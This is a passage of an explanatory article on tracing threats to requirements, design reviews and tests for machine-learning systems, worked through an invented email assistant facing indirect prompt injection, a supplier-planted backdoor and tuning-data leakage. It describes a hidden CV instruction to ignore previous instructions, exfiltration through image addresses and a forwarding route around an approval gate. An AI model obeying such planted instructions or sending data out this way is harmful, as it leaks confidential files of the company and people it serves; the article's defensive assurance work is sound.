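# Tracing threats to tests in the security assurance of machine-learning systems

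## What it means to trace a threat to a test

Security assurance is the part of engineering that provides good grounds for believing a system can withstand deliberate attack. A team lists the ways someone might attack the system, decides what the system must do about each, builds it accordingly and checks the result. Traceability is the practice of recording how these steps connect, so that anyone can start from an attack on the list and find the test that covers it, or find that no such test exists. Researchers have studied traceability since the 1990s, mostly for software whose behaviour programmers write out line by line. Machine-learning systems get their behaviour from data, which makes several of these connections harder to record and check.

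### The terms and the chain

A threat is a way in which someone could deliberately cause harm to or through a system, stated with the attacker's access and aim. Official definitions are usually wider. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), most definitions of *threat* cover "any circumstance or event" that could harm an organisation through its information systems, which includes accidents such as a flood in the server room. The narrower sense suits testing because, unlike a flood, an attacker who fails will try something else. Access and aim are included because a tester needs to know where to begin and what would count as a successful attack. "Hackers might get in" is too vague for this, but "a stranger guesses staff passwords on the payroll site's login page in order to read salaries" is specific enough to test.

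A security requirement is a statement of what the system must do or prevent, written so that someone can check it. For the payroll site, it might be that ten wrong passwords within an hour lock the account. A control is a technical or organisational measure for meeting a security requirement, in this case the counter that triggers the lock. One definition in NIST's *security control* entry also links a control to requirements. The requirement comes first because a company that buys a security product and then looks for a use has no standard to test it against.

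A test runs the system under chosen conditions and compares its behaviour with the requirement. Here a script could enter ten wrong passwords and then the right one, and the test passes if the site still refuses entry. The result is evidence, a record that bears on whether the system meets a requirement. Review findings, records of where a component came from and logs from the running system are also evidence. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed form for such records, with the requirement, the kind of check, the time and a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. If a requirement should have a test but has none, the paper's software enters "inconclusive" for it, so the missing test is visible in the results.

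A trace link is a recorded connection between two items, such as a threat and a requirement or a requirement and a test. NIST's *traceability* entry uses the phrase "discernible association", so a connection that exists only in one engineer's memory does not count.

The chain runs from threat to requirement, design, implementation, test and monitoring. On the payroll site, the design is to keep the count of wrong passwords on the server, since an attacker can bypass anything that runs in a web browser. The implementation is the code that does the counting, and the test is the script. Monitoring after release could be an alert when many accounts lock on the same night.

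NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) calls for every requirement to have a verification method, and for engineers to record, trace and maintain the evidence as the system changes. It also cautions that requirements and their verification are necessary but not sufficient to show that a system is secure enough, because the requirements may contain errors or gaps. Observation can show that a system is insecure but cannot establish that it is secure. An unbroken chain from threats to tests therefore covers only the listed threats, and the list may be incomplete.

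### Tracing in both directions

Arief and colleagues credit Gotel and Finkelstein with formally defining traceability as the ability to follow the life of a requirement both forwards and backwards. A documented connection may not work in both directions. *An Alignment Between the CRA’s Essential Requirements and the ATT&CK®’s Mitigations* (2025), which compares a European security law with a catalogue of defences, uses "link" for a one-way connection and "mapping" for a two-way one. Security teams need trace links that are mappings in this sense, so that they can find the threat from the test as easily as the test from the threat.

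Forward tracing starts from a threat and follows the links towards the tests. It reveals threats with no requirement and requirements with no test. Backward tracing starts from a test or a control and follows the links to a threat. It reveals tests and controls with no recorded reason.

The US space agency NASA makes both directions compulsory for its own software. The rule, NASA's *SWE-052*, belongs to a set of software engineering requirements whose current edition NASA (2022) published in March of that year. It obliges the project manager to "perform, record, and maintain" two-way traceability. For software in NASA's classes A, B and C, that means six sets of links:

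- from higher-level requirements to software requirements
- from software requirements to system hazards
- from software requirements to design components
- from design components to code
- from software requirements to their verification
- from software requirements to non-conformances, which are recorded failures to meet them

Classes D and F need only three sets each, and both must include verification and non-conformances. An earlier edition required links to "test procedures", but NASA has since changed the wording to "verification(s)". The new wording also covers requirements that people check by analysis or inspection, which matters when no test can verify a requirement.

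NASA's guidance also covers gaps. The team must design tests that verify every requirement, so an empty cell in the test column points to a problem with the set of tests. When tracing backwards, the team may find an "orphan", such as a piece of the design with no corresponding requirement. The project team and the assurance staff then discuss whether the orphan is necessary, and if it is, they add the missing requirement. Otherwise, there is a case for removing it, since NASA notes that unneeded features add complexity and more places for problems to occur. One requirement may need several tests, and one test may cover several requirements.

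An orphan test should be treated less strictly than an orphan feature. O'Reilly's *Validating That Threats Are Addressed* points out that security testers also create tests that no threat model prompted, for example by fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of malformed input). Such a test may expose a threat that nobody had thought of, which should then be written down. *TRACE* (2026), a method for threat modelling with help from language models, is stricter about claims in the threat model itself. The analyst must remove an untraceable claim, rewrite it as an assumption or record it as an open question.

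Most of the links in NASA's rule start from a requirement, and its closest equivalent to a threat is the hazard, a safety-engineering concept that need not involve an attacker. If a team identifies a threat but never turns it into a requirement, every requirement can have a passing test while the threat has none. For security, the chain therefore has to begin one step earlier, with the threat, as it does in the Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying the security of IT products.

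Many software teams fall short even of NASA's version. Arief and colleagues judge that engineers can rarely say, for a given version of the code, which tests cover each requirement, which requirements have no tests, and which clauses of the applicable standards the evidence supports. High-level requirements tend to be kept in a tender document or a ticket system and the tests in the code repository, and people reconstruct the links between them by hand, if at all.

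### What machine learning changes

The payroll lock is a few lines of code, and a reviewer can read them to see what happens at the tenth wrong password. A language model has no such lines, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts to fit the training data. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2023) cites earlier research that describes control moving from source code to data. NASA's link between design and code still works for the ordinary software around the model, but behaviour inside the model has no code to link to. For that behaviour, a team can at best record the training data, the training settings and the exact version of the model.

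Testing changes as well, because a single pass would be conclusive for the payroll site but is weak evidence for a language model. The password script gives the same result every time. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and most products choose each token partly at random from the likelier candidates, so the same email can get a harmless response today and a harmful one tomorrow. If a malicious email succeeds once in fifty attempts, a tester who sends it once has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and a tester who sends it ten times still has a chance of about 82%.

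An attacker can also act before the finished system exists. One threat listed in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, is data poisoning, in which someone adds malicious data to a training dataset to compromise the resulting system. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code, warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It asks them to document at least the source and collection time of public training data, so that they can later check whether a reported poisoning attack reached their datasets. These records provide evidence about the model's history that running the model would not produce.

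A company that deploys a model has often bought or downloaded it, and may know little about the data and decisions behind it even though it can query the model. Weaknesses can spread through such models. Chen and Babar cite a study of Android apps that use Google's TensorFlow Lite software, in which over 87% of the apps were structurally similar to each other and an attack succeeded against all ten of the representative apps. The UK code tells developers and operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. *SecMLOps* (2026), a framework for secure machine-learning development, goes further towards traceability. It requires a security check on every external pre-trained model and links that requirement to specific spoofing (false identity) threats in its own threat analysis, so a reader can look up why the check exists.

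Research on testing machine-learning systems still rarely makes such connections. Arief and colleagues review work in this area, including a well-known scoring guide for production systems and a large survey. They found that this work offers plenty of advice on what to test, but none of it defines a machine-checkable chain from a stated requirement through a measurement to a test result.

### An office assistant and three threats to it

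An invented example brings these difficulties together. A company buys a language model from a supplier and tunes it, meaning that it trains the model further, on its own records. The result is an office assistant that reads incoming email, looks things up in company files and can send messages. The security team writes down three threats:

- **T1.** An outsider who can do no more than send an email to the company hides instructions in it. The aim is to make the assistant send out confidential files.
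- **T2.** Someone with access to the model before the company bought it has planted a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. The aim is to control what the assistant does whenever the trigger arrives.
- **T3.** Someone who can question the assistant, but has no right to see the records used for tuning, gets it to reveal them. The aim is to obtain the personal or commercial details they contain.

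T1 is a case of indirect prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email. David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate adds hidden text to a CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate never accesses the recruiter's system. The recruiter gives the model the CV as data, and the model follows the hidden text as a command.

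Older software had a similar weakness in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the form's contents separate from the commands, so the database never executes what the attacker typed. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the company's instructions and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them. For this reason, David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and that in the worst case an attacker could do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow.

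For the office assistant, those tools include file search and outgoing mail. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) identifies the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The office assistant has all three. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes a real case in which a single crafted email could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant.

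The other two threats come from how the company obtained its model. T2 exists because the company did not train the original model and cannot inspect how the supplier did. T3 exists because the tuned model may reproduce parts of the files used to tune it, even after the company deletes those files from its servers. ETSI's standard defines a closely related attack, model inversion, in which an attacker infers sensitive information about the training data by analysing the model's outputs.

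A traceability matrix is a table of trace links that shows which items have no counterpart. NIST's *traceability matrix* entry describes the simplest version, a record of how the requirements relate to the design of one component. The assistant's matrix has a row for each threat and a column for each link in the chain, and its fifteen cells are all empty before the work begins. Following NASA's advice, the team gives every item its own identifier and fills in the columns from left to right as the work proceeds. Reading a row to the right traces a threat forwards, and reading left from any cell traces that item back to its threat.

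| Threat | Requirement | Design | Implementation | Test | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: hidden instructions in an email make the assistant send out confidential files | | | | | |
| T2: the purchased model contains a backdoor | | | | | |
| T3: the assistant reveals records from its tuning data | | | | | |

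## Turning threats into requirements that can be checked

The team first fills in the requirements column of the office assistant's matrix. To do this, it lists its assets and data flows, identifies the threats to them, chooses controls and writes requirements. The last two steps overlap in practice, because a team needs some idea of what the available controls can achieve before it requires a particular result. Threats T1, T2 and T3 are already in the matrix, but a real team would start with an empty list and need a way to find its threats.

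### Assets and data flows

An asset is anything an attacker might want to read, change or disable. Ordinary software has assets such as databases and passwords, and machine learning adds many more. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes the AI Exchange, a free guide to securing AI systems. The guide's *General controls* lists twelve kinds of AI-specific asset, including training data, model parameters, the model's intended behaviour, records of past experiments, and the documents and standing instructions that software automatically adds to the model's input. Model output is also an asset, and a team that does not trust the model or the training data should treat the output as untrusted. The office assistant's model came from a supplier, so this caution applies to everything the assistant writes.

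Mauri and Damiani's *STRIDE-AI* describes how each data asset can fail. Developers use validation data to decide when to stop training, and a single altered item can cause a false rise in the error and end training too early. The list of assets includes the requirements themselves, which can fail if the people who write them ignore how serious an information leak would be.

A data-flow diagram shows where data enters a system, which components handle it and where it leaves. In the office assistant, the model's input includes email from strangers and confidential files that the search tool finds. Its output goes to a tool that can send mail. Drawing these flows makes T1 easy to see, because they form a path from a stranger through the company's files and back outside. Arrows to the model from the supplier and from the tuning records reveal T2 and T3.

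The diagram should also record who is responsible for each part. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* distinguishes between using a hosted model, running a model obtained elsewhere, and training or adapting one. A company that adapts a model is responsible for the tuning data, the evaluation and the decision to release. The office assistant's owner has these responsibilities but still depends on the supplier for everything that happened to the model before the purchase.

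### Finding the threats

STRIDE is a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft. Its name is made up of the initials of six kinds of threat, each of which violates a security property. Mauri and Damiani kept the six threats and redefined the properties for machine learning:

| Threat | Property it violates | Meaning for a machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Anyone can verify that an output came from the model |
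| Tampering | Integrity | No unauthorised party can change or add to information in the model's life cycle |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Using the model reveals only its input and output |
| Denial of service | Availability | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Only authorised parties can give the model inputs and receive its outputs |

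The team goes through its assets and asks how the failure of each could violate one of these properties. T2 is tampering and T3 is information disclosure. T1 fits less well. It is closest to elevation of privilege, but an assistant that reads strangers' email is designed to accept input from everyone, so it violates the authorisation property even when nobody is attacking it. The harm in T1 comes from the model treating that input as a command, which the definition does not mention.

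Confidentiality can be defined more exactly, which is useful for T3. Suppose a developer trains a model *F* on a set of records *f*, then replaces one record *e* in *f* with a random record *r* and trains a second model *F′* on the result. *F* is confidential if someone who observes it can learn no more about *e* than they could by observing *F′*. Some models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, fail this outright. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels each new item by finding the most similar training item, so the training set is part of the model and anyone who receives the model also receives the data.

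MITRE ATLAS starts from attacks instead of properties. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, compiles this catalogue from observed attacks on AI systems and attacks that security researchers have demonstrated. The catalogue groups techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's intermediate goals, such as getting into the system or staying there. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a version with fourteen tactics. Prompt injection (AML.T0051) appears under four of them, because an attacker can use it to gain access, keep that access, acquire more privileges and avoid detection. ATLAS also has entries for backdoored models (AML.T0018) and data leakage from language models (AML.T0057).

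An ATLAS technique is too general to test by itself. The entry for prompt injection covers any attacker and any aim, so the team has to specify, for example, that the attacker can only send email and wants confidential files. Because ATLAS catalogues known attacks, it is also weakest at covering new ones.

OWASP AI Exchange sorts threats by whether the attacker gets in through the model's input, during development, or through conventional weaknesses in the running system. It provides a series of questions for finding the threats that apply, and lists controls for each. It also attaches a question to each stage of engineering. For the stage at which developers connect a model to a product, the question is "What can the model read, disclose, modify, or trigger, and with whose privileges?" Answering this for the office assistant would identify T1. T2 belongs to the development group. OWASP AI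 Exchange's *Development-time threats* treats backdoors in agents (models that can act through tools) as cases of data or model poisoning, including poisoning at a supplier.

These methods produce more threats than a team can handle at once, so the team has to rank them. Mauri and Damiani use DREAD, which scores each threat from 1 to 10 on five criteria, including damage and ease of exploitation. They concede that the scores are subjective and can be inconsistent. Counting incidents would be more objective, but it has its own bias. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not make OWASP's top ten for language models if OWASP ranked by raw incidents. OWASP says fewer successful attacks reach public databases because teams work hard to stop them. That may be true, but the same argument could justify a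 high rank for almost any threat with few incidents.

### From a threat to a set of controls

US federal agencies choose their security controls from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53. When Kressel and colleagues wrote *SAFE-AI* at MITRE, NIST had not yet revised the catalogue for AI, so they linked it to AI threats themselves. Their main table lists forty threats, each with the related ATLAS technique, a description of the concern, the relevant NIST controls and the residual risk. The table sorts the controls into four columns by whether they apply to the environment (infrastructure and network), the AI platform (the software around the model), the model or the data.

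The row for indirect prompt injection, which is T1, refers to AML.T0051 and has six controls, all in the platform column:

- least privilege (AC-06)
- review of audit records (AU-06)
- restrictions on who can change the system (CM-05)
- protection against malicious code (SI-03)
- system monitoring (SI-04)
- input validation (SI-10)

Another table shows which of NIST's default sets of controls, called baselines, include each control. Least privilege and input validation are only in the baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems. An agency that classed its email assistant as low-impact and used the default baseline would therefore miss both, even though least privilege limits what a successful injection can reach.

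The last step is a set of interview questions with model answers. For least privilege on the platform, the assessor asks what limitations stop the chat plugin from accessing sensitive information. The model answer restates the question as a statement, with "[XYZ]" in place of the limitations. A system owner could fill in "role-based" and complete the record without anyone finding out whether the limitations work. The row also omits penetration testing (CA-08), in which hired testers attack the system, although the row for backdoors includes it. Every step from ATLAS to the answer can be traced, but none of them measures how often a malicious email succeeds.

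Under residual risk, *SAFE-AI* notes that injected prompts can come from any uncontrolled data source, which limits how effective the controls can be.

A trace link can also lead to the wrong place. Someone working on T3 might look up AML.T0057, the ATLAS technique for data leakage from language models. In the *SAFE-AI* table, that technique is in a row about metadata, such as the times and network addresses of requests, and the controls in that row protect logs. The row on models that memorise sensitive training details has a different, general ATLAS reference, "External Harms". A program that checked only for empty cells would miss this problem, so a person has to read both ends of each link.

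### A catalogue of ready-made requirements

NIST's controls are broad, so a team still has to work out what each one means for its own system. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is closer to a finished set of requirements that can be checked. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in twelve chapters. The chapters run from the integrity of training data to monitoring, and they include the model supply chain, agents and adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail.

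Each requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI application, including internal tools. Level 2 is for production systems, customer-facing systems and systems that process personal data. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attack. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems. The office assistant would need at least Level 2 because it handles personal data.

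A companion wiki covers all 191 requirements over sixty pages. For each requirement, one column lists the attacks and incidents it defends against, another the audit steps, tools and evidence to collect, and a third the known gaps, such as immature tools and open research questions. The wiki therefore contains ready-made trace links from each requirement back to threats and forward to ways of checking it. The gaps column is especially useful because a team can consult it before promising something that nobody yet knows how to verify.

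Every requirement begins with "Verify that", but some are much easier to verify than others. An easy one is v1.0-C9.4.3, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." These credentials are the keys an agent uses to prove its identity to other systems. An auditor can compare the schedule with the dates on the keys, and two auditors would reach the same verdict. But the requirement sets no maximum interval, so a company that changed its keys every ten years would pass.

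The draft chapter *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security* addresses T1 directly by requiring a gate that blocks "privileged or irreversible actions" until the system has received and verified a person's approval. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* lists human approval for high-impact actions among the contents of the released version. A tester can easily check the gate by attempting an action without approval and seeing whether it is blocked. Because the gate is ordinary code, one test result is much stronger evidence than it would be for a language model. The company has to decide which actions count as privileged or irreversible. The draft's examples include financial transfers and "external notifications", so outgoing email probably qualifies.

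A requirement in the draft of chapter 11, *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance*, is much harder to check. It covers membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Simulated attacks must show "that attack accuracy does not meaningfully exceed random guessing on held-out data". If half the records in the test come from the training data, random guessing is right 50% of the time, but the draft does not specify whether 52% or 55% would be meaningfully higher. An average can also hide serious leaks. An attack that determines membership with certainty for ten records in a thousand and guesses the rest is right 50.5% of the time, which looks like chance.

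The same draft puts this requirement at Level 3, along with tests that use adaptive attacks. A team aiming for Level 2 with an office assistant would skip both, even though they are the most direct checks on T3 and T1. The levels are a sensible way to ration effort, but a team should go above its level wherever the threats on its own list warrant it.

Requirement numbers also change between versions. In the draft of chapter 9, number 9.4.3 covered audit logs that reveal tampering, but in the released standard it covers credentials. OWASP therefore recommends including the version in every reference, as in v1.0-C9.4.3. Without the version, a trace link could later connect a threat to an unrelated requirement even though nobody had edited the link.

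### Why a full checklist can miss a threat

A threat can require several controls, and a control can address several threats. *SAFE-AI* lists six controls for indirect prompt injection, and one of them, input validation, is listed for nine of the forty threats. A table by RAND, the US research organisation, links one control, restricting a model's interface to authorised users, to five threats, including model theft and excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than its task needs).

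Evidence that a control stops one threat doesn't show that it stops another, so each pair of threat and control needs its own test. For example, input validation is used against both prompt injection and "chaff", which is junk data that attackers send to overwhelm a system. A filter might stop all the chaff but miss every malicious instruction, because the instructions look like normal email. If the team records one passing test against "input validation", all nine threats appear to be covered.

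Some catalogue entries are also easy to satisfy with a control that does little. For example, an entry from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, requires systems to block or clean an input if validation detects malicious patterns in it. The entry sets no detection rate, so a validator that never detected anything would comply.

In *Towards Model-driven Trustworthiness Assessment of AI Systems*, Ekeh used public documentation to score eight systems built on language models against a fixed set of security requirements. All eight met less than 40% of the requirements. After Ekeh carried out a security analysis and applied controls to address the threats, all eight scored above 61%, which put them in the top band. These scores measure how much of the list the documented designs satisfy, so they depend on which requirements are listed. Ekeh reports no attacks on the systems,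 so the improvement does not measure how much harder they became to break into.

The most important threats missing from general catalogues are those that exist only in one company's system. Suppose the office assistant can email colleagues freely but needs approval to email outside addresses, and the print room's internal address forwards everything to an outside printing firm. A malicious email could tell the assistant to send a confidential file to the print room, and the file would leave the company without approval. An auditor could still pass the system on every check for approval and least privilege, because the approval step works as described and the assistant has only the permissions it needs. To find this threat, someone would have to map the company's actual mail flows.

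OWASP does not present its standard, AISVS, as a substitute for that work, and AISVS defines no method of risk assessment. It also omits requirements already in OWASP's older standard for web applications. The draft *Preface* gives SQL injection as an example and tells organisations to apply both. It is safest for a team to list its own threats first and then use the catalogue to look for omissions.

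### How complete is a threat list?

Trace links cover only the threats on the list. A team can check that each listed threat has a requirement, but it cannot find missing threats in the same way. To look for missing threats, researchers have usually compared a threat model with one that experts produced for the same system, though experts also miss threats and disagree with each other.

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, used a different standard, the known flaws in applications built to be insecure for security training. They chose AzureGoat, a cloud system with 7 known flaws, and VulnBank, a banking application with 63, including 10 in its AI customer support. They gave two tools the architecture, data-flow diagrams and descriptions of each application, but not the list of flaws. One was Microsoft's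 Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE. The other was their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which used the language model GPT-5 and had access to threat catalogues including ATLAS. An expert then counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat the tool identified described the flaw or the condition that made it exploitable.

| Application | Microsoft's tool | ThreMoLIA, best result |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | 4 of 7 (57.1%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |
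| VulnBank | 35 of 63 (55.6%) | 58 of 63 (92.1%) |
| Both | 39 of 70 (55.7%) | 65 of 70 (92.9%) |

ThreMoLIA's best runs found all ten flaws in VulnBank's AI customer support, while Microsoft's tool found none. This is good evidence that a general checklist can miss an entire class of threats in a system with a language model.

The overall comparison is less fair than the table suggests. ThreMoLIA's 58 combines the results of two configurations with different amounts of documentation, which found 54 and 52 separately. With only a data-flow diagram it found 46, still many more than Microsoft's tool. The researchers were assessing their own product, and the scoring did not penalise irrelevant threats, so a tool could score well by listing every possible threat. The two applications may also have been in GPT-5's training data. Adamov and colleagues renamed them to reduce that risk, but a model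 could still recognise a familiar design.

Even the best result missed five flaws that people had planted and documented. A team working on a real system has no complete list of flaws to check against, so it cannot calculate its coverage. The gain from combining runs suggests repeating the exercise with different inputs and merging the lists.

### Requirements for the office assistant

The obvious requirement for T1, "The assistant must be robust against prompt injection," can't be checked because it doesn't specify the attacker or the standard for success. One tester could correctly report success after sending ten well-known malicious emails, while another could correctly report failure after spending a month inventing new ones and getting a single file out.

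A better wording specifies the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the tolerated failure rate. The requirement should limit the attacker's chance of success over a whole campaign, because that chance grows with the number of attempts. Suppose the team tolerates one success in 1,000 malicious emails. If each email has that chance independently, an attacker who sends 100 has an almost 10% chance of getting at least one through, and an attacker who sends 1,000 has about a 63% chance.

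| Requirement | Wording | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | An attacker who can only send email to the company, but knows how the assistant's defences work, may send up to 100 emails and revise each in the light of the last. In at most 1 in 100 such campaigns does the assistant try to send anything from a confidential file to someone outside the company. | T1 |
| R2 | Whatever the model outputs, no message from the assistant reaches anyone outside the company until an employee has approved its full text and final recipients. | T1, T2 |
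| R3 | The company installs a model only if its files match the supplier's digital signature, and the supplier has documented the sources of the training data and everyone who could change the model before delivery. | T2 |
| R4 | A person who can question the assistant but cannot open the tuning records may ask up to 10,000 questions. For at most 1 record in 1,000 do the answers reveal a personal or commercial detail that the assistant would not have given without tuning on that record. | T3 |

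R1 counts the assistant's attempts to send a file, whether or not an employee later stops them. Otherwise, an alert employee could hide a weakness during the test by stopping files that a tired employee would let through. R2 is absolute because ordinary code can enforce it. A tester can even replace the model with a program that only tries to send forbidden messages. The words "final recipients" are there because of the print room.

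T2 cannot be handled the same way. "The model contains no backdoor" is clear, but the company does not know the trigger, and a backdoored model could behave perfectly on every test email and still fail whenever the trigger arrived. A tolerated failure rate would therefore mean little. R3 concerns the model's history, which the company can at least examine. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the files since the supplier signed them, but it would not reveal earlier tampering. R2 limits the damage by preventing a backdoored model from sending files out without approval. Neither requirement would stop a backdoored model from giving employees false answers, so a named person at the company has to accept that residual risk or refuse to buy the model.

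R4's comparison comes from Mauri and Damiani's definition of confidentiality. Without this comparison, a tester would have to count every correct detail as a leak, including lucky guesses and facts that the assistant had found through its file search. Leaks through file search are a separate threat and need their own row. One record in 1,000 may be too many if the records include medical files, in which case the company can leave those files out of the tuning data.

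The numbers in R1 and R4 are business decisions, and no standard specifies them. The company has to weigh the harm of a leak against the cost of prevention and testing. Testing costs more when the tolerated rate is lower, because a lower rate takes more trials to verify.

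## Design and implementation reviews

The next two columns of the office assistant's matrix, design and implementation, record how the team plans to meet requirements R1 to R4 and what it built. People check both mainly by reading diagrams, code, settings and records. OWASP's *Software Assurance Maturity Model* (SAMM), which organisations use to grade their own security practices, once had a separate practice for design review. SAMM justified it on the grounds that correcting an architectural flaw late in development can be expensive.

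### What a design review covers

Design reviewers start with the threat list, the requirements and the data-flow diagram. The diagram should show trust boundaries, the points where data passes between parts of the system that the team trusts to different degrees. Email from outside crosses a trust boundary when it enters the office assistant. The model's output crosses another on its way to the mail tool, because the team treats everything the model writes as untrusted. The US Food and Drug Administration asks medical device manufacturers for comparable diagrams.

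At the second of its three levels, OWASP SAMM has reviewers check each interface against all the requirements and identify the design feature that meets each one. They also follow the data flows, since some requirements depend on several components. A parallel set of activities starts from the threats. For each threat, reviewers identify the feature that counters it and judge how effective that feature is. They read any architectural decision records, which are notes of what the designers chose and why, and re-examine the assumptions behind those choices. They then link each threat to its countermeasure in a mapping document and log any unhandled threat as a defect. A defect is less easily forgotten than a remark made in a meeting because it normally has an owner and stays open until someone deals with it.

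An approval gate, an ordinary program between the model and the mail server, is the component responsible for R2. The gate works out the final recipients of each message, including any forwarding addresses, and holds external mail until an employee approves it. The designers considered instructing the model to ask for approval instead, but rejected this because a malicious email could override the instruction. The record should include this reason. Otherwise, an engineer who later finds the gate slow might replace it with such an instruction.

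### Showing that no path exists

A tester can try only some of the emails that an attacker might write, but for R2 a reviewer can cover all of them. The reviewer crosses the approval gate off the diagram and follows every remaining arrow from the model. If any route still leads outside the company, a message can bypass the gate. If no route does, no email can make the assistant send an unapproved message, provided that the diagram is complete and the gate works. This holds however the model behaves, even if it has a backdoor.

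Following the arrows can reveal routes that people don't think of as email. If the assistant's chat window displays images from the web, the employee's browser requests each image from an outside server. The model could write confidential text into an image's address, and the request would send that text to the server. Calendar invitations can also carry text to outsiders. The team has to block these routes or put them behind the gate.

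Reviewers cannot settle R1 this way, because it counts the model's attempts to send a file, including those the gate stops. Suppose the team adds a filter that looks for hidden instructions in incoming email. A reviewer can confirm that every email and attachment goes through the filter, but only testing can show how many malicious ones it misses.

### Reviewing what the team built

An implementation review compares the design with the code, the training pipeline (the data and programs that produce the model), the configuration and the permissions. For each design decision, reviewers find the part that implements it and record which version they read. In the approval gate's code, they might look for a bug that releases a message when the address lookup fails. They also list every account that can log in to the mail server. If the assistant's account is on the list, the assistant can bypass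 the gate even if the gate's code is correct. Reviewers should take this list from the live system, since a design document shows only which permissions someone intended to grant.

Reviewers of a training pipeline need to check more than its code. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) recommend keeping datasets under version control so that reviewers can see what changed. They also advise developers to lock the hyperparameters and record the reasons for them. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that control training but are not adjusted by it. McGraw and colleagues warn that hard-to-detect changes to these settings "would make an ideal insider attack". If the settings are in a separate file, a reviewer who read only the code would miss such a change.

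For T3, reviewers can search the tuning dataset for files that the company decided to leave out. If the medical files are absent from the version used for tuning, the model cannot have learned them during tuning. This search gives stronger evidence than asking the assistant about medical records and getting no answer, but it does not show how much the model memorised from the remaining records. McGraw and colleagues also suggest logging users' queries and reviewing the log for leaks, but caution that the log itself can become a privacy risk.

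### Out-of-date diagrams

A review applies only to the system the reviewers examined. Suppose a developer later lets the assistant open support tickets, and the ticket system automatically emails each ticket to a customer. The assistant can now send text outside the company without approval. The old diagram doesn't show this route, and every test of the approval gate still passes because the gate hasn't changed.

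Under SAMM, reviewers should update their findings as the design changes during development. A team can make these updates more reliable by requiring a new review whenever someone adds a tool, permission or model version. It can also compare the diagram with the live system's permissions and network connections.

Faster development makes it harder to keep security assessments and design diagrams up to date. OWASP SAMM's *Navigating the AI Frontier* describes "maturity inflation", in which a company begins using AI code generators to produce far more software but keeps its security score from before the change. The company's diagrams can go out of date for the same reason.

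### The missing link inside the model

A reviewer can trace R2 to particular lines in the approval gate, but can trace R4, which limits leaks from the tuning records, only to the dataset, the training settings and a set of test questions. The team cannot identify the parameters that stop the assistant from revealing a customer's address, so it cannot inspect them to see whether they would work on a new question.

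Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, explain how requirements enter a model without anyone writing them into it. The training data "encode the requirements we wish to be embodied in our ML model". Developers also derive a measure of error from the requirements, and training adjusts the model to reduce that error. They then check the model on separate data and, if it does badly, change the training data or the training process and try again. A programmer can fix a fault in the approval gate by correcting the faulty lines, but retraining can change behaviour throughout the model. The team therefore has to repeat its tests for every requirement that depends on the model, including tests that passed before.

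An argument for the model's security therefore has to rely on other evidence. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) replace the claim that a component has some property with the claim that it meets a set of requirements. To justify the substitution, a team must also show that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. For the office assistant, the team would have to show that meeting R4 amounts to keeping the tuning records confidential. For a sensor that uses machine learning, Bloomfield and colleagues build confidence from real and simulated trials and from evidence about the development process. A team can collect both kinds of evidence without knowing which part of the model fulfils a requirement.

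Their method also records "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. One defeater for R4 would be that nobody knows what inside the model prevents leaks, so an untested question might still produce one. The team should record this, because if the matrix only linked R4 to the dataset, a reader might assume that someone had fully traced the requirement.

Interpretability researchers study how trained models work internally, and Ashmore and colleagues already described the field as a focus of intense research in 2019. To supply the missing link, an interpretability method would have to find the part of the model that prevents a leak and show that no other part could cause the leak anyway. The second task is harder because it covers every possible input, and researchers can study the model's response to only some of them. Partial success would still help. If switching off one part of the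 model made leaks more common, the team would have good evidence that this part helps prevent them, though leaks could still occur by other routes.

### The Berryville analysis

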